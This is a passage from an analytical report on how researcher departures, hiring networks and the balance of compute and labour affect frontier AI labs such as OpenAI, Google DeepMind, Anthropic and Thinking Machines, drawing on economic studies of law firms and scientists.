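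Apple is now trying to prove a similar claim. In August 2026 it alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. In October OpenAI accused one of its own former employees of giving Apple files about an unreleased product, and asked the judge for time to investigate, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Neither company had proved its allegations by then.

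Both disputes centre on files, probably because copying them leaves a record. In practice, trade-secret law protects a lab's code and documents much better than it protects what its researchers have learned.

A researcher joining a start-up may have to sign a promise not to bring in or use confidential information from her old lab. OpenAI told the court that it requires this of every new employee. If the old lab sues, the new employer can cite the promise in its defense.

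### Why new labs lose people too

Other labs can hire a researcher away from a new lab as easily as the new lab hired her. Murati staffed Thinking Machines largely with people from OpenAI and other AI developers, and California law allowed those companies to hire them back.

Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late in 2025. On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that three more members of the founding team were returning to OpenAI. They were co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz. The next day, two other researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI.

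Zoph had been chief technology officer, and the two companies gave different accounts of his exit. Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory, which Kahn and Goldman cite. In public she said only that the company had parted ways with him and that Soumith Chintala would replace him, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) reported.

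Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. In her public post, she said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

In both accounts, Murati dismissed Zoph, but the reasons differ. The accounts may be partly compatible, since an employer can have a complaint about someone who is also planning to leave. If Simo's "several weeks" applied to Zoph as well as the other two, Zoph's talks with OpenAI began well before he spoke to Murati. Neither company responded to Kahn and Goldman on the record, and the allegation of unethical conduct remains unproven.

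The first reason Kahn and Goldman suggest for the departures is cash. Established companies were reportedly offering leading researchers cash packages from the high six figures into the millions. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff said that some were getting "insane packages to return to OpenAI" and that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The source is anonymous and was describing other people's motives, but the explanation is plausible.

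Thinking Machines could afford to pay well. It had about 100 employees in 2026, and paying each of them $1 million for a year would have cost 5% of its $2 billion seed round. But it could not have matched the largest offers. Meta was reportedly offering some people hundreds of millions of dollars, and ten packages of $100 million each would have used up half the seed round.

A new lab tries to make up the difference with shares, but these are riskier than they look. Suppose a researcher held Thinking Machines shares worth $10 million at the $12 billion valuation. In the earlier example, the company had a 6% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, and later funding rounds would dilute existing stakes by 40%. If it got there, her shares would be worth $500 million. Their average value would be $30 million, three times the paper value, but she would have a 94% chance of ending up with little or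 nothing.

An investor can spread this risk across several labs and usually has a liquidation preference, while an employee has one job and ordinary shares. A researcher could sensibly prefer $10 million in Google or Meta shares that she can sell within months to shares in a new lab with three times the average payoff. Shares in OpenAI or Anthropic fall between the two, because employees there could expect a listing sooner than those at a new lab.

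The people who left in January may also have had few vested shares to lose, because Thinking Machines had launched only eleven months earlier. On the yearly vesting schedule in this report's first example, someone who started at the launch and left in January would have kept no shares but given up very little time. Founders often negotiate better terms, so the example may not describe Zoph or Metz.

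Compute may have mattered too. Thinking Machines had few customers and could use almost all of its chips for research, but OpenAI has far more chips, and chip makers give priority to their biggest customers. Researchers care about how many chips their own projects can get, and nobody has published that figure for either company. Nvidia's supply deal with Thinking Machines came two months after the departures, too late to influence them.

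Some employees were also unhappy about the company's plans. By January it had released one product, Tinker, and some research on training methods. The former OpenAI researcher described "frustrations about the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but said the company had recently resolved them. At OpenAI, Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, and Zoph was to report to Simo, who led the product side, rather than to Mark Chen, the head of research. That arrangement might mean that the three wanted to build products, or only that Simo had recruited them.

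The former researcher's less flattering theory was that Simo saw hiring Murati's best-known people as a chance to damage Murati's attempt to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. There is no direct evidence for this motive, and OpenAI had an obvious use for experienced researchers who already knew the company.

One departure can also make the next more likely. If founders leave and investors cut their estimate of the lab's chance of success from 6% to 4%, a $12 billion company is worth $8 billion under the valuation formula given earlier. The remaining employees' shares are then worth a third less, so a rival can hire them away with a smaller offer. Further departures are not inevitable, though, and Thinking Machines still had enough people to release its first large model in July 2026.

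Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in the first half of 2025, and Ilya Sutskever refused. In July his co-founder Daniel Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence group, and Sutskever took over his job. A founder with enough votes can block a lab's sale, but Meta did not need Sutskever's consent to hire Gross.

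## What a researcher's move costs one lab and gives another

When Daniel Gross moved to Meta, Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive and Meta gained an experienced manager. The old lab's loss need not equal the new lab's gain. A researcher who is good at preparing training data has usually taught her colleagues how she does it, so her old lab keeps much of her know-how. She may also contribute less at her new lab if her best work depended on the people and chips at her old one.

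Frontier labs publish too little about their research for outsiders to measure how much one lab loses when a researcher leaves or how much another gains. The best measurements of what an employer loses come from law firms and universities.

### Leavers who found a rival

American law firms do not use non-competes, so a lawyer, like an AI researcher in California, can join a competitor or start one. *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) used US Census records that link employees to employers, and found that leavers hurt their old firm more when they started a new firm than when they joined a competitor, even after accounting for differences in the leavers' observable quality.

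The detailed numbers are in an earlier draft, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues' *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (2009). It covers every law firm in ten large states over more than ten years. Law firms pay out nearly all their revenue to partners and staff, so the researchers could estimate a firm's revenue by adding up everyone's earnings. They compared each firm with itself in other years to see whether revenue per employee was lower when more people had left over a five-year period.

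For each person who had left for a spin-out, annual revenue per employee was $269 lower. At a firm of average size, with 85 people, that comes to $22,865. People who left for established firms made no significant difference overall. The loss rose steeply with the leaver's pay, as these figures for an 85-person firm show:

| Leaver's annual pay | Left for an established firm | Left for a spin-out |
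|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to $100,000 | Revenue rose | No significant change |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | No significant change | $193,015 lower |
| $300,000 to $5 million | No significant change | $1,000,007 lower |

Campbell and colleagues explain the pattern through complementary assets, meaning what a person needs to make money from her knowledge. For a lawyer, these are mostly clients, a reputation and a team. If she starts her own firm, she can bring clients and colleagues and rebuild her old practice. If she joins an established firm, she brings less of the old firm with her, because the new one already has its own team and ways of working.

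The same draft suggests that highly paid people leave less often but are more likely to join a spin-out when they do. For a 35-year-old man with ten years at his firm, the estimated chance of leaving in a given year was 5.8% if he earned $100,000 and 3.8% if he earned $300,000. If he left, his chance of joining a spin-out was 16.6% at the lower salary and 21.8% at the higher one.

These associations may not be causal. If a firm is about to lose its biggest client, its best partners may leave to set up on their own because they know what is coming, and its revenue would have fallen even if they had stayed. The study also left out firms that lost more than 20 people in one pay class to spin-outs or to established firms in a single year, to exclude mergers. Its results therefore don't cover a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

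They also treat each departure as a separate event, though lawyers often leave in teams. A related study of law firms, listed among the U.S. Census Bureau's working papers, found that the size of a departing team hurt the parent firm more than the team's experience did. Its explanation is that two firms can use the same know-how at once, but a person can work at only one of them. By that reasoning, OpenAI should worry more about losing twenty competent engineers together than about losing one very experienced engineer, provided she has taught others what she knows.

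### Scientists who died or lost their posts

Researchers have more reason to leave a lab in decline, so it is hard to tell whether departures cause a decline or follow from it. Some economists have avoided this problem by studying cases where scientists were lost for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts with 10,349 elite American life scientists. Of these, 248 died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and the paper studies the 112 whose deaths were sudden. These scientists had on average 47 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The paper matches each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator was still alive, then compares how much the two published before and after the death.

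After a star died, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. If all 47 co-authors of one star lost that much, their combined loss would equal the output of 2.4 to 3.8 average co-authors, on top of the loss of the star's own future work.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars' co-authors had lost a source of ideas. The fall was steeper among those who worked on topics close to the star's, and among co-authors of the most cited stars. Losing help with grants does not seem to be the main explanation, because co-authors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, lost no more than the others did. The effect took several years to appear, according to a MIT News report on an earlier version of the study.

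Losing a star can also help other researchers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after an eminent scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field, while people who had never worked with the star published markedly more in it. A lab that loses a dominant researcher might similarly pursue ideas that the researcher had crowded out, if it has people with such ideas.

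Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied a much larger loss of scientists. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years, Germany had dismissed about 14% of its academic physicists, 13% of its chemists and 18% of its mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several people and others lost nobody, and Waldinger used that difference to study the scientists who stayed.

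*Peer Effects in Science*, a 2008 draft by Waldinger, covers 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists whose departments had lost colleagues published about as much as those whose departments had not, even when the lost colleagues had shared their specialism. But a physicist who lost a co-author of average quality became 12.5% less productive, and a chemist 16.5% less, though only if the two had published together in the previous four years.

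Even so, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found that losing 10% of its human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital to Allied bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. The departments seem never to have replaced the work the dismissed scientists would have done, even though the scientists who stayed mostly kept up their own.

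### What carries over to an AI lab

People who build a large model together are more like co-authors than like colleagues who only share a physics department. Suppose a researcher has five close collaborators, and each produces 12.5% less after she leaves. The lab loses her output plus about 0.6 of a researcher's output from the others. This estimate is probably too high for a rich lab, which can hire a replacement within months or move someone from another team. German universities after 1933 had more trouble replacing people because they had just driven out many of those they would have wanted to hire.

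Sudden deaths are a useful comparison because someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can no longer discuss confidential work with former colleagues, so their exchange of ideas about current projects stops, as it would after a death. An academic who changes universities, by contrast, can keep writing papers with her old colleagues. But studies of deaths leave out the help a departing researcher gives a competitor, which may be the largest cost of a departure.

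The law-firm study includes that cost, but lawyers' assets are unusually easy to move. Campbell and colleagues expected weaker effects in high technology, where more of the important assets are physical and belong to the company. A researcher who leaves OpenAI, for example, cannot take its chips or trained models.

The history of the semiconductor industry, which they also describe, suggests that physical assets don't always protect the parent company. Eight researchers left Shockley Semiconductor to form Fairchild, and Fairchild's staff then left to form a string of competitors, including Intel. Gordon Moore, who co-founded both Fairchild and Intel, recalled that the first group to leave Fairchild took its manufacturing "recipes" with them. Shockley and Fairchild both eventually closed or became marginal. The departing employees had to build new production lines, but they found people willing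 to pay for them.

Investors and chip makers now do the same for AI researchers, on a much larger scale than when the Amodeis left OpenAI. A departure should therefore hurt the parent lab more when the researchers who leave can easily raise money, because they can then rebuild more of what they left behind.

### Where AI staff go

The broadest evidence on the hiring side comes from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The study uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, collected by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. It tracks moves between listed companies headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia) for each year from 2010 to 2022.

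The study classes a move as an AI move, and the person as an AI hire, if the job they left had an AI-related title or description, based on a list of 213 terms. The new job doesn't have to involve AI.

AI hiring became much more concentrated. In 2010 the top tenth of hiring firms, with the three markets pooled, made 55.8% of AI hires. By 2022 they made 73.0%. In other occupations the top tenth made about 83% throughout, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring in 2022. Some of the rise may have occurred simply because AI jobs became more common. When they were rare, a firm that hired anyone often hired only one or two people, which limited the top tenth's share.

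Firms that had already hired many AI workers attracted new ones slightly more than in proportion to their past hiring. Li and colleagues modelled a firm's chance of making the next hire as proportional to its number of past hires raised to some power. If the power were exactly 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires would attract ten times as many new ones. They estimated the power at 1.046 for AI hiring in the United States, which means the firm would attract about 11 times as many. For AI hiring in Southeast Asia, the power was 1.239, or about 17 times as many. For other occupations in the United States, it was 0.965, or about 9 times as many.

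Yet firms lost their leading positions in AI hiring more often. The study's core is the top tenth of firms by network position in each market and year. The table shows how many core firms stayed in the core from one year to the next and how many outside firms entered it, averaged over the period.

| Market | Kept their place, AI | Kept their place, other jobs | Entered the core, AI | Entered the core, other jobs |
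|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% | 7.4% | 2.8% |

If every American core firm had the same chance of staying each year, only 20% would stay in the AI core for five years, against 61% in the core for other jobs. But Amazon and Alphabet, which ranked first and second in 2022, were surely much more likely to stay than a firm near the cut-off. Part of the difference between AI and other jobs is also probably noise. Fewer people change AI jobs, so a handful of hires can lift a smaller firm into the top tenth one year, and it can drop out the next.

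### How the study measures a firm's position

The study measures network position with PageRank, a formula Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A firm scores highly if it hires from firms that score highly. The formula divides 15% of the total score equally among all firms. It then divides 85% of each firm's score among the firms that hired its former employees, in proportion to how many each hired.

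Suppose there are three firms. Ten people leave firm A, all for firm B. Twenty people leave B, ten for A and ten for firm C. Ten people leave C, all for A. The scores add up to 1, so each firm starts with 0.05, and the scores have to satisfy these equations:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B/2 + C)

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × B/2

The solution is about 0.40 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.21 for C. B and C each hired ten people, but B scores almost twice as high because it hired everyone who left A, while C hired only half of those who left B.

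The result would be the same if 100 people had moved from A to B, because the formula uses only the share of each firm's leavers who go to each destination. A company can therefore gain a lot under this formula by hiring three people from a central firm that hardly anyone leaves. That may be a fair way to measure access to rare knowledge, but it is a poor measure of how much work the new employees can do.

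### Does a better position make a firm more valuable?

Li and colleagues compared firms' positions with their enterprise value, which is roughly the value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash, using 20,413 yearly observations of 3,329 firms. When a firm's score on a logarithmic scale rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value was 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for its assets, its cash and the number of people it employed in AI and other jobs.

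They also looked at firms that climbed the ranking sharply between 2013 and 2019. They paired each one with a firm in the same market and industry that had followed a similar path until then but did not make a similar climb. Afterwards, the 136 climbers with usable valuations had an enterprise value about 10% higher than their pairs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 21%.

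Climbing firms also increased their revenue, but the evidence that they earned more profit was inconclusive. Investors may have been right to expect profits later. They may also have been reacting to the same good prospects that attracted the new staff, in which case hiring did not cause the higher value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that possibility, which matching firms on their past can't rule out.

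The study also covers companies unlike the labs in this report. It includes only listed companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and every neolab fall outside it, and a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI would not appear. Its data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Walmart and General Motors are among its ten most central American firms, which suggests that most of the AI workers it covers did work very different from training frontier models. The study supports the general idea that investors value a company partly by whom it can attract, and earlier sections gave more direct evidence of that for neolabs.

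A new employee's value to a company may depend on where she worked before. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) followed AI workers as they moved among more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. They found that firms became more productive when they hired AI staff from other firms that had invested in AI, and that this benefit was two to three times as large as the equivalent for traditional information technology. They tested whether hiring was the cause partly by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes.

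The benefit came almost entirely from hiring people who had worked at firms that had few layers of management and often ran quick experiments. Such firms seem to produce generalists, who can adapt their knowledge to a new employer. If this applies to frontier research, someone from a lab of 50 people may be more useful to the next lab than an equally able specialist from a company of several thousand. But Wang and colleagues measured productivity across the whole economy, and a frontier lab may need the specialist more.

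### Counting moves between the leading labs

In Zeki's counts, the most informative recent ones, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. If the PageRank formula included private labs and those shares held for the whole network, Anthropic would receive about 21% of DeepMind's score and OpenAI about 12%.

Some coverage made the outflow sound much larger. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) claimed that half of DeepMind's talent was "quietly walking across the street", but then gave the same figure of a quarter of departing staff, which is a much smaller group. DeepMind was also hiring about two people for each one it lost, so about 200 people joined for every 25 who went to Anthropic. The newsletter also listed Jeff Dean among those who joined Anthropic, but he had left to found Discovery Loop.

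Zeki's hiring ratios imply that for every 100 people they hired, Anthropic lost about 5, OpenAI about 18, Meta about 33 and DeepMind about 50. These figures depend on each lab's growth, and they count a junior engineer the same as someone who leads the development of a model. The studies of law firms and medical scientists both found that losing the most accomplished people did far more damage.

### OpenAI after 2021 and 2024

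Around the end of 2020, OpenAI lost the group that went on to found Anthropic, but its models kept improving. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. If the departures slowed its research, the effect was too small to see from outside. Microsoft's growing support in those years may have hidden some of the damage.

OpenAI lost more through competition, though this took much longer to appear. Anthropic did not offer its Claude models to the public until March 2023, more than two years after its founders left OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion. Nobody can say how much of that OpenAI would otherwise have earned, since some customers would have chosen Google and others would have bought less AI. But even a tenth would be $1.7 billion a quarter, which is hard to match with any plausible estimate of the value of the research OpenAI lost.

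Anthropic's effect on OpenAI fits the pattern among law firms, where people who left did the most harm when they founded a competitor, but it is an extreme case. Safe Superintelligence has sold nothing, so it has taken no customers from OpenAI, though it does compete for staff, chips and investors' money. The average spin-out must harm its parent far less than Anthropic harmed OpenAI.

In 2024 OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever in May, John Schulman in August and Mira Murati in September. It promoted Jakub Pachocki to replace Sutskever as chief scientist, and in September it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Work on o1 had begun well before the departures, so its release is weak evidence of how they affected OpenAI.

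By November 2026, two and a half years after Sutskever left, a serious loss of ideas would have had time to start showing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was then one of the two highest-ranked models on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. OpenAI had evidently not needed Sutskever to stay at the frontier, but it might have been further ahead with him. If OpenAI's spending on compute tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grew about fifteenfold over that period. A lab with that much more compute would probably make progress even if its researchers had become somewhat less inventive.

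### Google after June 2026

Zeki's percentages don't show how senior Google's losses were in 2026. On 18 June Noam Shazeer, a vice-president of engineering who co-led the Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. The next day John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he would leave for Anthropic after nearly nine years, as Singh (2026) reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had shared the technical leadership of Gemini with Shazeer, followed in August, so Google had lost all three within about two months.

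The Week's *Google* (2026) called the departures from Google an "exodus of AI talent". *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, argued that the best people were gathering at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google's advertising business fitted badly with their aims. One of the three moves it presented as proof of a trend was Andrej Karpathy's, to Anthropic's pre-training team in May. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and, as the article notes, never worked at Google.

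Shazeer had left Google before. He and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. According to 钛媒体, he quit in 2021 because Google would not release a chatbot he had helped develop, and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google rehired him through a deal worth about $2.7 billion. The deal also covered a licence to Character.AI's technology and its investors' shares, so Google paid less than that for Shazeer himself. He stayed less than two years after returning.

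Google's models did well in the months after he left. On 28 October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These results came four to five months after Shazeer's announcement and about three months after Dean left. Both men had probably helped plan these models, and Google kept the data, the code and its own TPU chips.

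The rankings show that Google could finish and release strong models without them, but not whether it will find the next important idea as quickly. If the studies of scientists' deaths are a guide, a slowdown would appear in models released from about 2028 onwards, by which time Google will have hired many other people. Jumper's best-known work was in biology, so the effect of losing him would appear in DeepMind's scientific research rather than in Gemini's ranking.

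The moves may also hurt Google in different ways. Shazeer and Jumper joined companies with large research teams, where each would be one of many strong researchers. Dean left with three long-standing colleagues to start a company, Discovery Loop, and among law firms that kind of departure did more harm. But Google has invested in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing power, so it will recover some of what it lost if the company succeeds. A law firm usually cannot do this when its partners leave.

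### Meta after its 2025 hiring campaign

Meta gained researchers from these moves, including Gross and Andrew Tulloch. In 2025 it reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million, according to Wang and colleagues.

Such pay is small next to what a large lab spends on compute. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $19.4 billion a year on research compute. A researcher who found a way to get the same results from 1% less compute would save a company of that size about $194 million a year. A $200 million package paid over four years costs $50 million a year, so saving about a quarter of 1% of that compute would cover it. But it is hard to know in advance who will find such an improvement, and whether the lab would have found it anyway.

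In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign that a company with top researchers cannot always use what they know. The lay-offs are poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true. They came only a few months after the main hiring, and a company may cut jobs to make room for people it prefers. Yann LeCun also left to found AMI Labs, so Meta was losing experienced researchers while it recruited new ones.

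Meta's spending on hiring had not put it in the top three of Artificial Analysis's index by November 2026, well over a year after the campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held those places. A new team has to learn to work together, build its data and tools, and run experiments before it trains a large model. Even Anthropic's founders, who already knew one another, took more than two years to release a public product. Among the listed firms that moved up the hiring network, the difference in value was also small in the first year and generally larger later.

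Meta also recruited many of its researchers individually, from several labs. If much of a researcher's value depends on close collaborators, as the evidence from physics and chemistry suggests, these hires will contribute less at first than they did in their old teams. Meta's models of 2027 and 2028 would be a fairer test of the campaign. Even if those models are strong, it will be hard to credit the new researchers alone, because Meta has been buying huge amounts of computing power for them to use.

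## Whether people or computing power limits progress

Most new labs have plenty of talent but few chips, so whether researchers or chips contribute more to progress is an important question for them. Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much an organisation produces from a given mix of inputs.

### Researchers and chips in one formula

A common version for research is:

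Y = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, C is compute and L is research labour, each scaled to start at 1. The weight on compute, a, is between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a lab short of chips can make up for much of the shortage with more or better researchers. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits what the plentiful one can contribute, as when a haulage firm has more drivers than lorries.

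Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab gets ten times as many researchers but no more compute. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times what it was. Output can never more than double in this case, because adding researchers shrinks only the second term in the denominator, and the first term alone gives 1/0.5 = 2. If σ = 1, then ρ = 0 and the formula becomes C^a·L^(1−a), which gives √10, or about 3.2 times. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5·√10)², or about 4.3 times.

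Now take a new lab with as much research labour as a frontier lab but 1% of its compute:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lab's output, as a share of the leader's | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Gain from doubling its researchers | 0.5% | 41% | 89% |
| Gain from doubling its compute | 98% | 41% | 8% |
| Labour it needs to match the leader | No amount is enough | 100 times the leader's | 3.6 times the leader's |

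This lab should stop hiring and spend everything on chips if σ is 0.5, but spend almost everything on researchers if σ is 2. Labour here measures work done, so a researcher who does the work of three counts as three. Even so, a company of 50 people would struggle to supply 3.6 times a leader's labour.

In all three cases, a researcher adds more at the lab with more compute per researcher. If a new lab has a tenth of the leader's compute per researcher, one more researcher adds 3% as much output there as at the leader when σ is 0.5, 32% when σ is 1 and 66% when σ is 2. If pay depended only on research output, the leader could therefore always outbid the new lab. Founders have to offer something else, such as a line of research the leader won't pursue.

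The formula gives unrealistic results at the extremes. With σ = 2, it implies that a lab with no compute would still produce a quarter of the leader's output, but nobody could do a quarter of OpenAI's research without computers.

### Estimates for AI labs

Almost no good estimates of σ exist for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of none and instead uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With σ at 0.7 and a at 0.5, unlimited researchers would raise output about fivefold. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of 1 for scientists and compute in its main model. The weight a also matters. If σ is 1 but compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, ten times as many researchers would raise output by a factor of only 2.2.

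Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. Because they could not observe research output, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose and computing got cheaper. If labs choose the cheapest mix that gets the work done, compute per employee should rise in proportion to (wage/price of compute)^σ, so σ can be estimated from the size of the response. They had 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

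The first version of the model gave σ = 2.58, meaning that when the price of compute relative to staff halved, labs used about six times as much compute per employee. On that estimate, researchers and compute are good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the lab's largest, and those models keep growing, so an experiment that was large in 2020 was small by 2024 standards. This version gave σ = −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments doesn't increase progress.

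The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the period, the labs devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If compute was getting cheaper relative to staff, that looks like a switch towards the cheaper input. But if the labs needed full-size experiments, whose price rose faster than wages, they were spending more on something they could not do without.

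The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a report by The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a lab can run, which is the input the second version is supposed to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which is probably one reason the second version fits the data almost perfectly.

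The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate, reported earlier, that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, because spending that OpenAI classed as training may include models it never released. An error in the ratio would bias both estimates of σ if it drifted over time, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, but not if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year. Nobody has published enough years of figures to check. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor.

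I would put little weight on either number.

 The disagreement does show what the answer depends on, which is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Whether small experiments are enough

If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a lab could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one large run. The lab could then learn a lot with few chips, and people who were good at such predictions could replace a lot of compute.

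Some of the most important improvements in algorithms are hard to see at small scale. In 2025, Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale tests and a survey of other work accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute used. A lab that could only afford to train small models would therefore have seen a much smaller improvement than a rich lab. Gundlach's team found that the benefits of many other innovations depended little on scale, so a small lab can still make useful discoveries, though perhaps not the largest ones.

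An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models. Within a week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI had been short of people or ideas, more of those chips would have stood idle. However, chip use doesn't show whether research is useful, and the new experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

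OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show which input was responsible.

### Chinese labs without American alumni

Chinese labs offer a rough test of how much a newcomer needs people from OpenAI or its rivals. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 performed close to OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared four months earlier. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has also come near the frontier.

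In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, mostly universities rather than frontier labs. Moonshot is a less clear example of homegrown talent, because its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked with researchers at Google and Meta.

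A lab can get close to the frontier without hiring alumni of the leading American labs. This weakens the idea that a spin-out's main asset is the know-how its founders brought from their old employer. Talent may still be important, since DeepSeek recruited from China's best universities and its researchers were evidently very good.

The usual objection is that these labs learned from the leaders in other ways. Google published the transformer, and Meta and others released open-weight models that newcomers could study. A lab can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, and Anthropic has also accused Moonshot.

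Learning this way lets a lab that is behind skip some experiments, but it helps much less with overtaking, since a lab in front has nobody to copy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models' research ability, leaves Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 out of its trend line because neither was a frontier model when it came out.

Chinese companies have made progress even though American export controls restrict their access to the best chips. This doesn't show that researchers can replace compute, because copying could explain the same progress whatever the value of σ. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money, which suggests that it couldn't easily make up for a lack of chips by hiring more researchers.

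### Research labour that runs on chips

In 2026 the leading labs began using AI agents to add research labour without hiring. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, according to the company's September report.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of delegated tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices.

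The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn valued expert researchers' time at $119 an hour, or $952 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's cost is presumably lower than its list price.

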